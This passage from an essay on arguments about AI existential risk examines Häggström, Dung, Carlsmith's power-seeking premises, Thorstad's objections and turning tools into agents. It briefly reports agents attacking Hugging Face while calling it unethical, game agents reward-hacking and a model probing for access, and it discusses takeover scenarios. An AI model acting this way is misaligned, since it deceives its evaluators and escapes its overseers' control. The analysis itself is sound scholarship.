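He also finds an ambiguity in the two lists of thoughts. A thought may be accessible in the weak sense that the AI can consider it, or in the strong sense that the AI can conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it will not conclude that it is. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing all humans would not change the number of wins, then the thought that killing all humans is bad is false, and good reasoning would lead the AI to reject it.

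This reply depends on what "bad" means. Häggström admits that his argument would mostly fail if three claims were true together: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but does not rule it out. Let t be its probability and r the probability of catastrophe if it is false. If objective morality would also protect humanity, the overall risk is

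(1 − t) × r

With t = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the risk falls from 10% to 8%. This demanding form of moral realism would remove most of the risk only if it were very likely to be true.

Häggström supplies the bridging premise that Müller and Cannon found missing, that an agent able to question its final goal will usually keep it. He supports this premise by reasoning about an agent with one fixed goal and no other standard to judge it by. He acknowledges that this reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. The premise is much less secure for agents built on language models, which may have several conflicting goals or goals that change with the prompt. Their goals might change on reflection, but not necessarily for the better.

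### Later responses

Dung supports Häggström by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence might write the best papers on ethics ever published and still not care about doing what is right. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motivation to avoid it. Dung answers that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, these philosophers would say that it had never made a sincere moral judgement, but the AI would have been just as dangerous.

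Dung also offers evidence from current AI. Developers can train a program to excel at collecting almost any reward, including a pointless one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because this earned points. He leaves open whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward.

When the paper appeared, one of its authors started a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* A commenter objected that the first premise was worded too strongly, since most people who worry about AI believe that it *could* escape human control, not that it certainly would. The authors agreed that the argument might not need the stronger claim. Another commenter pointed out that people are generally intelligent but pursue very different goals for decades, from proving a theorem to exterminating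 other peoples, which is strong evidence against the idea that general intelligence reliably leads to good goals.

Another shift in what "AI" refers to may weaken the standard argument more. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that writers move from the claim that a superintelligence *could* have terrible goals to the claim that it probably will. This changes the subject from any possible agent to the agents that developers will actually build. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so the second claim needs evidence about training, such as cases where developers rewarded something other than what they wanted.

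Others deny that intelligence and values are separate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper therefore calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic. But this evidence is about organisms, and neural networks acquire their abilities differently, so applying the conclusion to AI requires a further premise connecting the two. Evolved values can also be bad for others, as a wolf's are for sheep.

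*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could count as intelligence. Developers might then build AI that can object to the goals people give it. This is a proposal about what to build, and it does not show that more capable AI will have this ability by default.

### Carlsmith's argument from power-seeking

Joe Carlsmith specifies much more precisely which AI he means. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he considers systems with three properties:

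- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. ("Models" here has the older meaning of representations.)
- Strategic awareness: their models of the world represent reasonably accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

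He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems | Agents that someone could build |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | Developers and buyers of such agents |
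| It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | How agents would behave on the inputs they would meet in use |
| Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways with serious effects | Deployed agents and what they can reach |
| This will grow until humanity permanently loses power | Many agents together, and the people who might stop them |
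| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | The value of humanity's future |

The first five premises all concern the same kind of agent, so the argument passes the substitution test. It also avoids Müller and Cannon's objection, because an APS system only has to excel at some important tasks. None of the premises requires a self-modifying AI. But APS systems are goal-directed agents by definition, because they act "in pursuit of objectives", and it is an open question whether current agents are goal-directed.

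The definition of planning is deliberately broad. The Alignment Newsletter explains that a system does not need a literal planning algorithm, since human thinking would also count. It also distinguishes a system that would seek power on *some* inputs from one that actually receives such inputs. A laboratory test can reveal the tendency, but only evidence about deployment shows how often it leads the system to seek power in practice.

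Carlsmith first estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*. Six premises would give 5% if each had a probability of about 61% given the earlier ones, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. So someone can think every premise is more likely than not and still consider the catastrophe unlikely.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the argument differently, into the claim that some capable AI will develop the wrong goals and the claim that some of this AI will seek power to achieve them. Separating the claims is useful because the evidence may support only one. For example, an AI that overvalues polite customers has a wrong goal but may have little use for power.

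People can still equivocate when they apply the argument to a product. Someone who says "This company sells agents, so Carlsmith's argument applies to them" needs evidence that these agents have all three properties. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence of planning but weaker evidence of strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test scored them.

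### Thorstad's objections

The claim that many agents will seek power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three claims that writers on the subject tend to merge:

- Power would help many kinds of agent to achieve their goals.
- Many kinds of agent are likely to pursue power.
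- Many kinds of agent are likely to pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To move from the first claim to the third, one has to show that an AI would care so little about anything else that it would accept the ruin of humanity. Showing that its goals are slightly wrong is not enough. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody should expect it to seize power.

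Mathematical results have a similar gap. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a simple model of decision-making, agents tend to keep their options open under most ways of assigning values to outcomes. Thorstad objects that the result is little help in predicting how a particular agent will behave. Suppose a man can help an old lady cross the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to distribute the four values among the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. That does not make him 75% likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a random draw.

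Turner and colleagues' model does not include training, so the argument has to assume that training selects values more or less at random from all the possibilities. Evidence about training could still support a weaker version of the argument. For example, OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded its research model for probing. That probing is a tendency towards greater access that did not arise by chance, though it is far from a wish to disempower humanity.

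One of Thorstad's own arguments also needs a premise connecting a current model to superintelligent agents. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and the reply was no, with moral reasons. He takes this as evidence against assuming that superintelligent agents would understand human instructions too crudely to notice what people really want.

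The evidence comes from a chat system that answered a hypothetical question, but the conclusion is about agents far more capable than any that exist. It is reasonable to expect a more capable AI to understand the instruction at least as well as GPT-4o did, but much less certain that it would act on that understanding. OpenAI's agents described their attack on Hugging Face as unethical and carried it out anyway. GPT-4o's answer therefore weakens the argument that AI will misunderstand people, but not the argument that it will understand them and do something else.

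### The case against relying on the distinctions

People can also use the four terms to dismiss a risk too quickly. A developer who says "this is a model, not an agent" may be right, but turning the model into an agent can take little work, since a competent programmer can write a simple scaffold in an afternoon.

If many people have access to the model, someone will probably write one. When each of n people has an independent probability p of connecting the model to a certain tool, the chance that at least one of them does so is

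1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10,000 people each independently have a one in 1,000 chance of turning an AI tool into an agent, the probability that at least one of them does so is more than 99.99%. Gwern's argument that businesses will turn tools into agents suggests that the chance for each person is often much higher. The fact that an AI is not an agent is therefore reassuring only if something prevents people from making it one.

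Tendencies from training can also carry over from a chat assistant to an agent built on the same model. For example, training models to refuse requests in plain text reduced unsafe tool calls in some of them. Someone who dismisses a worrying test because "that was a different system" must also assume that the difference between the systems affects the result.

A test of one system can be evidence about another without being proof. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 20% chance that its planned refund agent will overpay. It first tests the model in chat, using a test that fails 60% of models that would overpay as agents and 30% of those that would not. If the model fails, the chance that the agent will overpay rises to

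(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.33

The retailer should neither ignore this result nor treat it as settled. It should test the agent itself before customers use it.

Definitions can also hide a risk. If recursive self-improvement requires AI to do everything itself, a laboratory can avoid the term by having a person approve each step. Conitzer doubts that such approval always means much. He gives the example of a judge deciding on bail who learns that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". Even an experienced judge may rarely go against the label. A researcher approving a change that no human fully understands would be in an even weaker position.

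Some serious risks do not require an agent, so showing that a system is not an agent does not rule them out. Sienicki and Sienicki include harmful human use, organisational failure and a gradual loss of human influence among the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. A government could come to depend so heavily on AI advice that its officials can no longer judge that advice, even if the AI never takes an action.

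But Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. The phrase "one engineering step away" can cover steps of very different difficulty. Enabling an existing payment tool may take one click, and writing a basic scaffold may take a few hours. Building an agent that reliably pursues a plan for months, despite unexpected obstacles, may require research that nobody has done. Anyone who says that a danger is one step away should say what the step is, who could take it and how soon.

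The retailer's chat assistant, for instance, cannot pay out money today. If any employee can give it access to the bank account by changing one setting, the company should assess it as an agent now.
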